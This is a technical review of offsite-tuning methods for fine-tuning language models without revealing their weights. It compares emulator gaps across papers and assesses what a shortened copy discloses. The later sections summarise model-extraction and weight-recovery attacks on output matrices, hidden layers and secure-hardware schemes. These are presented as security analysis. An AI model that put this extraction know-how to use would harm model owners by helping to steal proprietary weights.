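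In a real exchange, neither side can measure all four scores, because the data owner has only the emulator and the model owner has no data. Xiao and colleagues picked the learning rate that gave the best emulator performance, since a real customer would return the adapter trained at that rate.

None of the conditions compares the tuned emulator with the untouched full model, which the emulator often outperforms. A customer would care about that comparison because they could use the full model without any tuning.

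### The trade-off on GPT-2-XL

The emulator for GPT-2-XL keeps 16 of the 44 middle layers. Xiao and colleagues tested it with and without distillation, which they ran for one pass over a thirtieth of the Pile, a large collection of text. After training the adapter on the Wikipedia articles in WikiText-2, they measured these perplexities:

| | Tuned emulator | Plug-in | Emulator gap |
|---|---|---|---|
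| Without distillation | 30.48 | 19.69 | 10.79 |
| With distillation | 17.64 | 14.94 | 2.70 |

The untouched model scored 20.44 and full fine-tuning brought this to 13.58, so tuning could improve the score by at most 6.86 points. An adapter trained with the undistilled emulator achieved 0.75 points of that improvement (11%), while one trained with the distilled emulator achieved 5.50 points (80%).

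That improvement has a drawback, because the distilled emulator by itself has a perplexity of 17.64, already better than the untouched model's. A customer who only needed a model of Wikipedia text could keep the emulator and be better off than with the full model as sold. The undistilled emulator gives the customer no such reason to keep it, but its benefit is barely enough to justify the exchange.

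Xiao and colleagues consider the remaining gap clear enough to protect the model owner. The gap does still offer some protection, since a perplexity of 14.94 is better than 17.64, but distillation removed three quarters of the original gap.

OPT-1.3B shows a weaker version of the same trade-off. With 8 of its 20 middle layers kept, distillation lowered the plug-in perplexity from 14.63 to 13.15 and the emulator's from 18.44 to 15.54. (Xiao and colleagues describe the plug-in improvement as 2.47 in their text, but the perplexities they report differ by 1.48.) The untouched model scored 31.48, much worse than even the undistilled emulator. Much of what tuning teaches here is probably the style and formatting of the articles, which a weak copy can also learn.

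The gap also depends on the task. On HellaSwag, GPT-2-XL's distilled emulator scored 35.8% and the plug-in model 41.6%, but on the science quiz SciQ they scored 92.7% and 93.2%.

### Larger models and image models

For models with about 7 billion weights, Xiao and colleagues didn't have the computing power to distil the emulator or to fine-tune the full model. They could therefore check only that the plug-in model beat the untouched model and the tuned emulator. These are averages over eight question-answering tests, calculated from their individual scores, with the WikiText perplexity beside them:

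| | OPT-6.7B, average accuracy | OPT-6.7B, perplexity | BLOOM-7.1B, average accuracy | BLOOM-7.1B, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layers kept | 18 of 28 | 18 of 28 | 12 of 26 | 12 of 26 |
| Untouched model | 48.4% | 24.24 | 46.0% | 15.34 |
| Tuned emulator | 35.6% | 13.48 | 42.0% | 22.40 |
| Plug-in | 53.0% | 10.78 | 52.1% | 14.58 |

For OPT-6.7B the emulator gap in accuracy is 17.4 points, the widest in any of these language-model averages. Yet the same emulator has much lower perplexity on WikiText than the untouched model. An owner who looked only at question answering would think the emulator was nearly useless, even though its perplexity alone would suggest a serious rival.

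OPT-6.7B's emulator also keeps a larger share of its middle layers than BLOOM's (64% against 46%), yet it does worse on the questions. It even scores below the undistilled emulator of the much smaller OPT-1.3B, which averages 43.2%. A retention rate that gives a wide gap on one model is therefore little help in predicting the gap on another. Better training settings might have narrowed the gap for OPT-6.7B.

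With image models, the gap between the emulator and the full model nearly disappears. Xiao and colleagues tested EVA and CLIP, two image-recognition models with about a billion weights each, on six sets of pictures of subjects such as flowers, cars and pets. Their adapter consisted of four layers at each end plus the part that assigns the label, and they distilled the emulators. EVA averaged 96.3% with the emulator and 96.7% with the full model, and CLIP averaged 95.3% and 95.7%. On one set of everyday objects, CLIP's gap was 0.02 points.

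The plug-in models matched or nearly matched full fine-tuning, so the method worked very well by that measure. But a customer who can already identify 96.3% of the pictures without the full model has little reason to pay for it. Xiao and colleagues suggest that these tests are too easy to separate large image models from small ones, and they expect a wider gap on harder tasks.

### Could quantization or weight pruning do the job?

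Xiao and colleagues also tried making the emulator by quantizing the middle layers and by pruning their smallest weights. Layer dropping gave the best plug-in performance as the emulator shrank, and it was the only one of the three methods that left a clear gap.

Mildly quantizing or pruning the middle layers keeps all of them and barely changes what they compute, so the data owner receives something close to the full model.

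Stronger compression can still produce a gap without layer dropping. Two of the later methods produce one by simplifying the attention matrices, and one of them keeps every layer. The 2023 comparison therefore supports layer dropping over ordinary quantization and weight pruning, but not over every alternative.

### Reusing the layers that remain

*CRaSh* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2023), short for clustering, removing and sharing, tries to choose the layers better. It groups adjacent layers whose outputs are similar, keeps the central layer of each group, and deletes the others. It then runs each kept layer again in place of its deleted neighbours, which restores the emulator's depth without adding distinct weights. None of this requires training. The method also spreads the four trainable layers evenly over the remaining ones instead of placing them at the ends.

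On OPT-1.3B, this raised the average plug-in score from 46.5% with even spacing to 48.4%. The experiment also directly compares evenly spaced layers with layers chosen by measurement, which is rare. When Zhang and colleagues left out the sharing step and spread the trainable layers evenly in both versions, their scores averaged 46.7% for even spacing and 46.2% for clustering. The gain therefore came from reusing the layers, and these figures don't support their description of clustering as slightly useful.

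The owner doesn't need the customer's data to form the groups. The plug-in score averaged 34.6% over four tests when Zhang and colleagues grouped the layers using the customer's own kind of data. It averaged 34.7% with other question-answering data and 33.1% with Wikipedia text.

For OPT-6.7B, plug-in accuracy came close to that of full fine-tuning when the emulator had 50% to 60% of the model's layers. Even an emulator with six of the 32 layers, four of them trainable, produced an adapter that improved the full model.

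Three of the scores reported for the OPT-1.3B emulator before tuning look like a copying error. They are 84.3% on SciQ, 34.2% on the reading test RACE and 4.7% on WebQuestions, which are almost exactly the full model's scores. Without sharing, the emulator scored 43.3%, 23.6% and 0% on these tests, while its other five results were identical with and without sharing.

### Learning which layers matter

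Yao, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *ScaleOT*, replace unimportant layers with very small networks instead of leaving gaps. To find out which layers are unimportant, they repeatedly build trial models in which about half the layers have been replaced, and compare their losses on held-out text. With $N$ trial models at a time, the reward for trial $j$ is

$$r_j = e^{-\mathcal{L}_j} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} e^{-\mathcal{L}_t}$$

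where $\mathcal{L}_j$ is its loss. Suppose three trials have losses of 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4. Their rewards are +0.0085, −0.0005 and −0.0079. Every original layer that was present in the best trial gains importance, and every one in the worst trial loses some. Between these comparisons, the method trains the small replacement networks, so both improve together.

The most important layers then become the adapter. By default, ScaleOT replaces a quarter of the layers with the small networks. It also lowers the rank of the attention matrices in the remaining middle layers, which stores them in less detail. Yao and colleagues tried this on the MLPs as well, but it damaged the plug-in model as much as the emulator. When they reduced only the attention matrices, the emulator deteriorated quickly and the plug-in model slowly.

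The effect is easy to see on GPT-2-XL's WikiText perplexity:

| | Tuned emulator | Plug-in | Emulator gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small networks only | 16.62 | 14.60 | 2.02 |
| Small networks and simplified attention | 20.65 | 15.95 | 4.70 |

With simplified attention, the tuned emulator is slightly worse than the untouched model, which scored 20.44, and the adapter achieves about 65% of the possible gain. The plain distilled emulator reached 80% but beat the untouched model. If the owner cares about that comparison, ScaleOT offers the better compromise, though its copy is larger. It has 1.05 billion weights, while the 20-layer copy that Xiao and colleagues made has about 0.78 billion by the same count.

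ScaleOT has separate settings for the share of layers replaced and for how much attention is simplified. Replacing more layers made both the emulator and the plug-in model worse. Simplifying attention further mainly hurt the emulator. Yao and colleagues found a wide range of usable settings on OPT-1.3B, as long as they replaced less than half of the layers.

### Keeping the gradient while raising the loss

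Distillation improves the emulator overall, including on the task itself. But training the adapter requires only useful gradients from the emulator, and a model can in principle have a high loss and still give the right gradients.

Yao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GradOT*, build this into the way they compress the model. For a change $\delta$ to a matrix in the middle, they calculate

$$\text{score}(\delta) = \lVert H\delta \rVert_1 - \lambda\,(g \cdot \delta)$$

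Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that matrix and $H$ holds the second derivatives. The term $H\delta$ estimates how much the gradient will change, and $g \cdot \delta$ estimates how much the loss will rise. The setting $\lambda$ controls how strongly the method favours a higher loss. A lower score is better.

Suppose two ways of shrinking a matrix both change the gradient by 0.2, but the first raises the loss by 0.1 and the second by 0.5. With $\lambda = 1$, their scores are 0.1 and −0.3, so GradOT picks the second, which has the lower score. Someone compressing a model for speed would pick the first because it raises the loss less.

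GradOT keeps every layer but lowers the rank of the attention matrices and removes neurons from the MLPs. This leaves about 60% of the middle layers' weights in OPT-1.3B and 70% in models of around 7 billion weights. It also needs no training. Yao and colleagues report that preparing OPT-1.3B took about 10 minutes, compared with 5 hours for ScaleOT and 60 hours for the distillation in the original method.

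The formula relies on approximations that hold for small changes, and removing 40% of the weights is a large change. The experiments partly support the formula. On OpenBookQA, a science test, raising $\lambda$ for the attention matrices from zero to its highest value lowered the tuned emulator's score from 29.2% to 26.0%, and the plug-in model's only from 31.6% to 30.2%. Raising it for the MLPs lowered the emulator's score from 29.6% to 24.6%, but the plug-in model's fell further, from 33.0% to 26.4%. The test has only 500 questions, so each score has a standard error of about two points and the smaller differences could be chance.

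Zhong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LLEOT*, take the idea further. They argue that existing emulators remain too capable and invite misuse. Their method builds an emulator whose loss is higher than the full model's by a fixed margin. If $a$ stands for the adapter's weights and $c$ for the margin, the ideal is

$$L_{\text{emulator}}(a) = L_{\text{full}}(a) + c$$

The gradient of a constant is zero, so both sides have the same gradient at every $a$, and the adapter that is best for the emulator is also best for the full model. The emulator's perplexity is $e^c$ times the full model's. Given GPT-2-XL's fully tuned perplexity of 13.58, a margin of $c = 0.41$ would be just enough to keep the emulator from beating the untouched model, and a margin of 1 would raise the emulator's perplexity to 36.9.

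In this ideal case, a poor emulator can still produce a good adapter. An owner can only approximate this case, because the margin has to stay constant for every adapter that training passes through, on data the owner has never seen. Zhong and colleagues prove that the margin raises perplexity and keeps the gradients aligned, and they report strong adaptation in their experiments.

### Several data owners and a harder task

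In the methods so far, one customer has all the data. With FedBiOT, Wu and colleagues let several data owners train one adapter together. Each owner trains its own LoRA corrections for 30 steps and sends them to the model owner, who averages them, giving more weight to corrections from owners with more data. The model owner then realigns the emulator with the full model on public text and sends out the new versions. Wu and colleagues repeated this cycle 500 times in their experiments. A penalty discourages each data owner from moving the adapter far from the shared version in one cycle.

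Wu and colleagues tested LLaMA-2-7B on GSM8K, the school mathematics test. The untouched model solved 13.4% of the problems when given worked examples.

| Middle layers kept | Method | Tuned emulator | Plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Offsite-tuning | 3.0% | 9.9% |
| 80% | FedBiOT, two-layer adapter | 3.7% | 15.2% |
| 80% | FedBiOT, four-layer adapter | 3.4% | 15.2% |
| 50% | Offsite-tuning | 2.3% | 7.6% |
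| 50% | FedBiOT, two-layer adapter | 2.1% | 11.8% |
| 50% | FedBiOT, four-layer adapter | 1.8% | 14.0% |

Ordinary offsite-tuning made the full model worse at both retention rates, even with all the training data in one place. The emulator gap was still 5 to 7 points, so the method would have seemed to work if judged by the gap alone.

FedBiOT beat the untouched model at 80% retention, but the margin was small given that each score has a standard error of about one point. At 50%, the version with the two-layer adapter scored lower than the untouched model, and the one with four layers solved eight more of the 1,319 problems, which could easily be luck.

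The emulators were nearly useless at mathematics even with 80% of the middle layers kept, which fits the finding that mathematical ability fails early when layers are removed. An adapter trained on them could still improve the full model slightly.

On programming problems, FedBiOT with a two-layer adapter held up better than offsite-tuning as more layers were removed. These are the shares of problems solved at the first attempt:

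| Language | Offsite-tuning, 80% kept | FedBiOT, 80% kept | Offsite-tuning, 50% kept | FedBiOT, 50% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 13.2% | 14.9% | 8.8% | 13.3% |
| Java | 9.6% | 12.9% | 4.6% | 9.5% |
| C++ | 8.8% | 9.8% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Go | 4.9% | 10.0% | 3.3% | 7.7% |

Wu and colleagues don't report the untouched model's scores on these problems, so it is unclear whether the tuning helped at all.

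FedBiOT attributes its advantage to the repeated realignment and the penalty. But it also moved the whole adapter to the top of the model, where the adapter's gradients no longer have to pass through the emulator, and it didn't test the three changes separately. Moving the adapter did reduce the computation per token, from 10.3 to 5.9 billion operations with 22 middle layers and four adapter layers. But the data owners have to receive an updated emulator each cycle, which raises the traffic per cycle from 4.2 to 15.7 megabytes.

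### How the methods compare on OPT-1.3B

Only the single-customer methods were evaluated on the same tests. The table gives their average accuracy on eight question-answering tests for OPT-1.3B. The original model averages 42.5%, and the fully fine-tuned model averages 49.9%.

| Method | What the emulator contains | Tuned emulator | Plug-in | Emulator gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spacing | 8 of 20 middle layers | 43.2% | 46.5% | 3.3 |
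| Even spacing, distilled | 8 of 20 middle layers, retrained | 46.6% | 49.0% | 2.4 |
| CRaSh | 8 middle layers, reused to restore the depth | 43.6% | 48.4% | 4.8 |
| ScaleOT | About 14 middle layers with simplified attention, plus small networks | 46.2% | 49.9% | 3.7 |
| GradOT | Every layer, with about 60% of the weights | 45.0% | 49.8% | 4.8 |

The emulators differ in size, so this comparison between methods isn't fair. ScaleOT and GradOT may have higher plug-in scores partly because their emulators contain more weights. The eight tests together have a sampling error of roughly 0.4 points, so the difference between ScaleOT and GradOT is meaningless. GradOT's plug-in model and emulator both score 1.4 points higher than CRaSh's, so the gap between plug-in model and emulator is the same for both methods.

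Every tuned emulator in the table beats the untouched model, but much of the advantage comes from WebQuestions, a test in which the model has to write the answer itself. The untouched model scores only 4.6% on it, while the tuned emulators score between 21.8% and 28.4%. Without that test, the untouched model averages 47.9%. The two emulators that received training, one from distillation and one from ScaleOT, still beat it, at 49.8% and 49.1%, while the other three fall slightly below it.

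An emulator's score before tuning is a poor predictor of its score afterwards. GradOT's emulator starts lowest, at 27.3%, but scores higher than two of the others after the data owner trains its adapter. A customer who keeps the emulator will keep the tuned version, so the low starting score is weaker evidence of protection than Yao and colleagues suggest.

On OPT-6.7B, the newer methods raise the plug-in average from 53.0% to about 55.5%. The tuned emulator improves from 35.6% with even spacing to 48.2% with CRaSh, 50.3% with ScaleOT and 50.2% with GradOT. The owner therefore gives away a copy that is 13 to 15 points better in exchange for a gain of about 2.5 points in the full model. The ScaleOT and GradOT emulators again score above the untouched model's 48.4%.

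GradOT's reported advantage over even spacing on LLaMA-7B is also too large. Yao and colleagues put it at 4.1 points, using a SciQ score of 83.5% for even spacing, but Zhang and colleagues, who ran that baseline, list 93.5%. With that score, the advantage is a little under three points.

### Choosing a retention rate

A model owner can't measure the emulator gap on the customer's data, so the first step is to find similar public data. Ideally, this data covers more than one kind of task, because OPT-6.7B's emulator looked weak on questions and strong on Wikipedia text. The owner can then act as both owner and customer, train the adapter on the public data, and measure all four scores.

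Starting without distillation makes sense because dropping layers alone takes almost no compute. For a model with about 7 billion weights, keeping half of the middle layers is a reasonable starting point for question answering. Mathematics and code may need 80% or more, and even then the plug-in model could be worse than the untouched one. The owner can lower the share of layers kept until the plug-in model no longer beats the untouched model by a useful margin, then return to the previous setting. Keeping more layers than this makes the emulator more capable and slower to train against.

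If no rate gives a good enough adapter, the next step is to repair the emulator gradually through distillation. The GPT-2-XL results compare only no distillation with a full pass over the chosen text. A shorter run might have produced most of the improvement in the adapter while leaving the emulator worse than the untouched model. None of these studies tested this, but an owner could do so by saving the emulator at intervals during distillation and training an adapter with each version. Simplifying the attention matrices afterwards also weakens the emulator, and in ScaleOT it reduced the plug-in model's performance fairly little.

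How wide the gap has to be depends on what the customer would do with the emulator. A gap of 2.4 points means 24 more correct answers per thousand questions. That may be worth paying for in a medical setting but not in a casual chatbot, especially since the customer can run the emulator privately for free. If the tuned emulator already beats the untouched model, those 24 extra answers are all the owner can charge for. If no combination of rate and repair leaves a gap the customer would pay for, as with the image models, the owner shouldn't send out a copy.

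## What a shortened copy gives away about the full model

Owners usually judge the safety of a shortened copy by its emulator gap, but a customer who receives the copy gets more than a score can measure. It may disclose five things about the full model:

- some of its original weights
- its architecture, such as the width of the residual stream
- part of its capability
- enough about the missing layers to rebuild them
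- text that it memorised in training

The gap measures only capability, and it assumes that the customer trains nothing but the adapter.

### Twenty original layers

Dropping layers doesn't change the ones that remain, so a customer with the undistilled 2-16-2 copy of GPT-2-XL has 20 of the 48 original layers, four in the adapter and sixteen in the emulator. The customer also has the embedding table, which the copy needs to process text and which GPT-2 also uses as its output head.

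Xiao and colleagues count 1,475 million weights in the 48 layers, or about 30.7 million per layer. GPT-2-XL has embeddings for 50,257 tokens and 1,024 positions, with 1,600 numbers each, which adds 82 million. In millions of weights, the customer's share of the model is

$$\frac{20 \times 30.7 + 82}{48 \times 30.7 + 82} = \frac{696}{1{,}556} \approx 45\%$$

(The previous section's figure of 0.78 billion for this copy counts the embedding table twice.) The customer can read all of these weights directly from the file, without an attack.

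Anyone who knows that the full model has 48 layers can also use the even-spacing rule to work out which layers were kept and how many are missing between one kept layer and the next.

Distillation trains the sixteen emulator layers, so only the adapter and the embeddings in the customer's copy still match the original exactly. These have 205 million weights, or 13% of the model. But the sixteen layers started from the original weights, and Xiao and colleagues don't report how far distillation moved them. Further training can leave clear traces of the starting point. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), attackers exploited the resemblance between the weights of a privately fine-tuned model and those of the public model it came from. Distillation also teaches the emulator to compensate for the missing layers,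 so the customer gets a more capable model, though fewer of its weights are exact copies.

Releasing several copies can disclose more than any one of them. Suppose the owner of GPT-2-XL sends one customer the 16-layer emulator and another an undistilled emulator with 22 of the 44 middle layers. The two copies share only ten middle layers. If the customers pooled their copies, they would have 28 of the middle layers and 32 of the 48 layers overall, or about 68% of the weights. An owner can prevent this by keeping the same layers for every customer. In FedBiOT, the owner sends out a realigned emulator in each of 500 cycles, but the study didn't test whether the series reveals more than a single copy.

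The copy also reveals almost all of the architecture, including the width, number of attention heads, MLP size and vocabulary. The main thing missing is the full depth, which the owner may have already published.

A shortened copy contains the full model's output matrix exactly, whereas outsiders without a copy have had to work to recover it only up to an unknown linear transformation. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the width and, to that extent, the output matrix of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 through the company's ordinary paid service. The output head in these models turns a vector of a thousand or two numbers into tens of thousands of scores. The scores can vary in only as many independent directions as the vector has numbers, so counting those directions gives the width. For GPT-3.5 Turbo,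 they recovered the width for under $200 and estimated that the matrix would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their services in response.

### What the emulator gap leaves out

In ScaleOT, Yao and colleagues call the performance difference between the two sides the key factor for model privacy. The survey *Privacy in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2024) describes offsite-tuning as ensuring privacy. Xiao and colleagues were more cautious in their own study, writing that they "have yet to fully demonstrate" that the method leaks no information about the model or the data. They called for research into whether someone could reconstruct the full model from the emulator and adapter.

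As of December 2026, no later study appears to have tried to rebuild a full model from an emulator. Work on private fine-tuning often focuses on protecting the customer's data. For example, *Navigating the Designs of Privacy-Preserving Fine-tuning for Large Language Models* (Shi, Ouyang and Wang, 2025) reports protection against attempts to reconstruct the customer's data, and *PrivTune* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2025) also aims to protect users' data.

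A wide emulator gap doesn't show that the weights are safe. If an owner trained a new 20-layer model from scratch and it scored the same as the undistilled GPT-2-XL copy, both by itself and when used to train the adapter, the gap would be the same. But the new model would contain none of the original weights.

Even as a measure of capability, the gap depends on the customer leaving the emulator frozen, and nothing in the file enforces that. A customer could train all 20 layers on the private task, or first improve the whole copy by training it on public text. Distillation made the emulator much better without adding a layer, which shows that there is room for improvement. The customer lacks the full model as a teacher and might not improve the copy as much, but ordinary fine-tuning can recover much of the lost performance without a teacher, as it did for the BERT models that Sajjad and colleagues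 shortened.

The emulator that Zhong and colleagues deliberately weakened needs the same scrutiny. The obvious test is to train all of its weights, as a customer could, and see whether its loss stays high.

### Can a customer rebuild the missing layers?

The closest experiments are in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which studies a different arrangement. A company installs its model on a customer's machines and runs a few layers inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware that even the machine's owner can't look into. The customer can see and fine-tune all the other layers. Huang, Li and colleagues presented their method for choosing which layers to hide, called SOLID (SCARA in an earlier version), at the language technology conference EMNLP in 2025.

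They attacked this arrangement to see how well it holds up. Their attacker knows the architecture of the hidden layers and can query the working model, seeing both its answers and the vectors that leave the hidden part. The attacker then trains randomly initialised replacements on 51,000 examples, drawn evenly from MMLU questions and a general set of instructions. The targets were Llama2-70B, Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B, Phi-2 and Phi-1.5. Success is the *distillation ratio*:

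$$R = \frac{\text{average score of the attacker's replica}}{\text{average score of the original model}}$$

These are the ratios for Llama2-70B, with the overall figure averaged over the benchmarks:

| Hidden part | Share of weights hidden | All benchmarks | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 1.25% | 77.9% | 96.7% | 79.6% |
| First two layers (SOLID) | 2.5% | 21.9% | 36.8% | 0.02% |
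| All but the first six layers, with noise added to the output | 92.5% | 21.8% | 38.3% | 0% |
| Everything | 100% | 22.8% | 36.5% | 0.06% |

An overall ratio of 22% means the attack failed, because guessing earns points on multiple-choice tests. Hiding the first two layers was as effective as hiding the entire model. (SOLID's share is two layers out of 80, or 2.5%, as in Huang and colleagues' detailed results, though they put it at 1.25% in their discussion.) Hiding only the last layer gave little protection, though the replica still recovered some abilities better than others. It reached just 40% of the original's score on Natural Questions, a test of factual recall.

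On Llama2-7B, increasing the attacker's data from 51,000 examples to 500,000 raised the ratio from 86.5% to 96.9% when the last layer was hidden, but only from 25.3% to 25.8% under SOLID.

When Huang and colleagues hid one layer of Llama2-7B at a time, the ratio stayed near 20% for every position before about the fourteenth of its 32 layers, then rose. They call this point the transition layer. In Phi-2, where they hid layers in pairs, only hiding the first pair gave strong protection. In OPT-350M, a much smaller model, hiding the middle layers worked best, so hiding early layers doesn't give the most protection in every model.

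They also prove a theorem about the transition for an idealised, infinitely deep model with attention and shortcuts but no MLPs. The attacker copies every layer exactly except one hidden layer, and replaces that layer with one whose weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. If the hidden layer lies below a certain relative depth, then with probability one every token's final vector becomes a multiple of the same vector, so the replica can't distinguish the tokens. Above that depth, the theorem guarantees only that some models avoid this collapse on some inputs.

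The theorem applies even to a replacement that is almost right, because an infinite stack of layers can amplify any error. A 32-layer model, however, may amplify a small error very little. Training also adjusts the replacement's weights toward the right answer instead of drawing them at random. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem, and their results differ from model to model.

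SOLID chooses which layers to hide without running trial attacks. It fills the first $l$ layers with random weights and measures the loss before any training. It then picks the smallest $l$ for which this loss is at least 95% of the loss with every layer randomised. In four of the models, this starting loss predicted the attacker's average success well, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.98, but in OPT-350M the correlation was only −0.33.

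### What this suggests about offsite-tuning

Offsite-tuning gives away the layers that SOLID would hide. With GPT-2-XL, the customer receives the first three layers, and the missing ones start at the fourth. If GPT-2-XL behaved like Phi-2, all the missing layers would lie where hiding protects least. If its transition came at the same relative depth as in Llama2-7B, about a dozen of the 28 missing layers would lie below it and might protect the rest. The arrangement that exposed the first six layers of Llama2-70B also resisted the attack, but it hid far more of the model than offsite-tuning does. That study did not test GPT-2-XL.

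SOLID's attacker can query the whole model from the start, whereas the offsite-tuning customer at first has only the copy. After returning the adapter, the customer can usually query the tuned model too, and already knows the layers at both ends exactly. But to rebuild GPT-2-XL, the customer would have to replace 28 layers, which contain about 860 million weights in total, while SOLID's attacker has to replace only one or two layers.

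The customer may not need to rebuild anything, because a shortened copy already works. Filling a model's hidden layers with random weights can ruin its predictions, but the distilled GPT-2-XL emulator has a perplexity of 25.12 on WikiText before any tuning, compared with 20.44 for the full model. In SOLID's larger models, a low starting loss made a replica easier to train. If the same holds here, the emulator is a good starting point. This is an inference from one kind of attack to another, but it gives the owner good reason to run the test.

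### Extraction through queries

A customer who can query the full model may learn more about the layers left out of the copy. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* covers only the output matrix, which the customer already has. In *Clone What You Can't Steal* (2025), Gharami, Aluvihare and colleagues recovered an output matrix with fewer than 10,000 queries, then trained a small model to replace the rest. The attack took under 24 hours of processor time.

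The six-layer replica's perplexity was 7.31% higher than the target's, but this result is less alarming than it sounds. The target also had only six layers, and the replica's reported loss was 7.58. If that loss is the usual average per token, the replica's perplexity was about 1,960, so neither model could predict text well.

In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) recovered weights from a single MLP inside small image-recognition Transformers. They could send the MLP any vector and read its exact output. The way the output curves as the input changes depends on the MLP's first weight matrix. With 8,193 queries, they recovered the directions of that matrix's rows with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.94, depending on the activation function. They then fitted the remaining weights and put the rebuilt MLP into the original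 classifier, which gave the same answer as before on more than 92% of images. Rounding the outputs or adding noise hindered the attack until they adjusted the attack to compensate.

An offsite-tuning customer can't send vectors to the hidden layers one at a time, so this attack doesn't apply directly. It matters for an owner who also offers split inference, in which different machines run different parts of the model. The number of queries also grows with the square of the width $d$:

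$$\text{queries} = 2d^2 + 1$$

The image models had a width of 64. An MLP in GPT-2-XL, with a width of 1,600, would need at least 5.1 million queries.

A model is easier to copy when less of it is secret. *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) showed this for a public model, RoBERTa-large, with a company's private LoRA adapter added. In several existing protocols, the data owner who supplies the training examples sees some results of each training step. The data owner could use the internal vectors for one batch of 32 examples to fit a copy that agreed with the company's adapter on 99.2% of test inputs.

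Output scores alone gave about 94% agreement, but on the three easier tasks, a model that the data owner trained without any of the company's results already agreed on up to 92.2% of inputs. The leak was clearer on the hardest task, where the copies agreed on 83% to 93% of inputs and the independent model on at most 72%. VeilTune prevents the leak by encrypting the whole training step, and its accuracy was within 0.3 to 1.7 points of ordinary training.

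The VeilTune result shows that internal vectors can reveal nearly as much as the weights that produced them. In offsite-tuning, however, the customer trains the adapter and the secret is instead the middle of the model, which is much bigger than a LoRA adapter, so the result doesn't show that 32 examples would expose a missing layer.

### Memorised text and fingerprints

A language model can memorise passages from its training data, and removing layers may not erase them. If the full model gives each token of a memorised 50-token passage a probability of 99%, it will reproduce the whole passage about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). If the shortened copy gives each token 90%, it will do so only 0.5% of the time, and a quick test might miss the passage. But the copy's perplexity on the passage is still 1.11, far lower than on ordinary text, so someone who already has the passage could tell that it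 was probably in the training data. This is called membership inference.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that SOLID doesn't prevent membership inference. A shortened copy makes this easier in one respect, since the customer can run unlimited tests without the owner noticing. The risk is greatest when the owner fine-tuned a public model on private text. *Privacy in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* warns that attackers can use the public model as a reference. A passage that the copy predicts much better than the public model does probably came from the private text.

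A fingerprint is a feature that shows which model a copy came from. The undistilled copy contains sixteen middle layers identical to the original's, so the owner can recognise an unaltered leak by comparing files. Further training would make exact comparison useless, but the copy can still resemble the original. Zhou and colleagues assume that an attacker can use standard fingerprinting methods to identify the public model behind a disguised, fine-tuned one. An owner could also use such methods on a leaked copy.

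Other fingerprints rely on a secret prompt that triggers a particular reply. Removing layers or repairing the model afterward could make the prompt trigger that reply less reliably or not at all. The owner should test the prompt on the finished copy and again after further training.

### Would secure hardware be safer?

Running the entire model in secure hardware would avoid handing over readable weights, but it has made models about 50 times slower, according to *TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024). The paper also warns against protecting only a few layers, since attackers can copy the unprotected ones and restore the rest with little training.

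TransLinkGuard shuffles the rows of the weight matrices in every layer and keeps the correct order in secure hardware. The ordinary processor does most of the arithmetic using the shuffled weights, and the secure hardware reorders the vectors between steps. Li and colleagues concluded that an attacker had almost no advantage over someone who could only query the model.

Two studies have since found weaknesses in this type of protection. In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) attacked a version that prepares its masking noise in advance to save time. The noise was predictable because it was always a combination of vectors from the same small set. They recovered the secrets of one layer of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights in about six minutes, and their attack also worked on models with 405 billion. Generating fresh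 noise at every step would remove this flaw but is too slow for the secure hardware.

Zhou and colleagues found a shared weakness in several schemes that shuffle, scale or mask weights. Their attacker knew the public model that the owner had fine-tuned, collected several disguised versions and had at most 1% of the task's training data. This was enough to build good replicas of models with up to 1.5 billion weights. They propose a stronger disguise but tested it only against their existing attack, so they don't claim it is secure in general.

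That attack needs a public version of the model to compare with, which a model developed from scratch doesn't have. A shortened copy could provide one for the layers it contains, so giving out an undistilled emulator could weaken the protection of the same model elsewhere.

*ObfuscaTune* (Frikha, Walha and colleagues, 2025) offers a more direct alternative to offsite-tuning. The full model and the customer's data both go to a cloud provider, and the customer receives no copy. Secure hardware holds about 5% of GPT-2-XL's weights, and random matrices disguise the rest. On the question-answering test WebQuestions, the tuned model scored 32.6%, compared with 19.9% for offsite-tuning. Part of that difference comes from the training set-up, since ordinary fine-tuning scored 32.4% in the *ObfuscaTune* experiments but 26.4% in those of Xiao and colleagues.

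Frikha and colleagues argue mathematically that the disguise is secure, because infinitely many sets of weights would fit what the cloud provider sees. They didn't try to break it, and they simulated the secure hardware with an ordinary processor. Given the results for similar schemes, their argument is weak evidence of security without an attack to test it.

Some recent graphics processors, including NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips, have secure modes. Zhou and colleagues leave these out of their analysis, and Saini and colleagues note that limited availability still slows their adoption. If the whole model fits on such processors and both sides trust them, the customer can send encrypted data to them and the owner has no reason to make a shortened copy. All the attacks above assume that the secure hardware works perfectly, so both sides still have to decide whether to trust it.

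### Lower retention, weaker copies and contracts

Keeping fewer layers predictably reduces the share of weights disclosed. With 8 middle layers instead of 16, the GPT-2-XL customer would hold 29% of the model instead of 45%. The share can't fall below 13%, because the adapter and embeddings always go to the customer. Keeping fewer layers doesn't hide the architecture, and the adapter may improve the full model less.

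Reducing the rank of the attention matrices, as ScaleOT does, is a reasonable way to limit the emulator's capability but a poor way to keep the weights secret. Attention accounts for only a third of the weights in a GPT-2 layer, and ScaleOT leaves the rest, the MLPs, at full rank. A low-rank version of a matrix also preserves its strongest patterns, so even the attention weights are only partly hidden.

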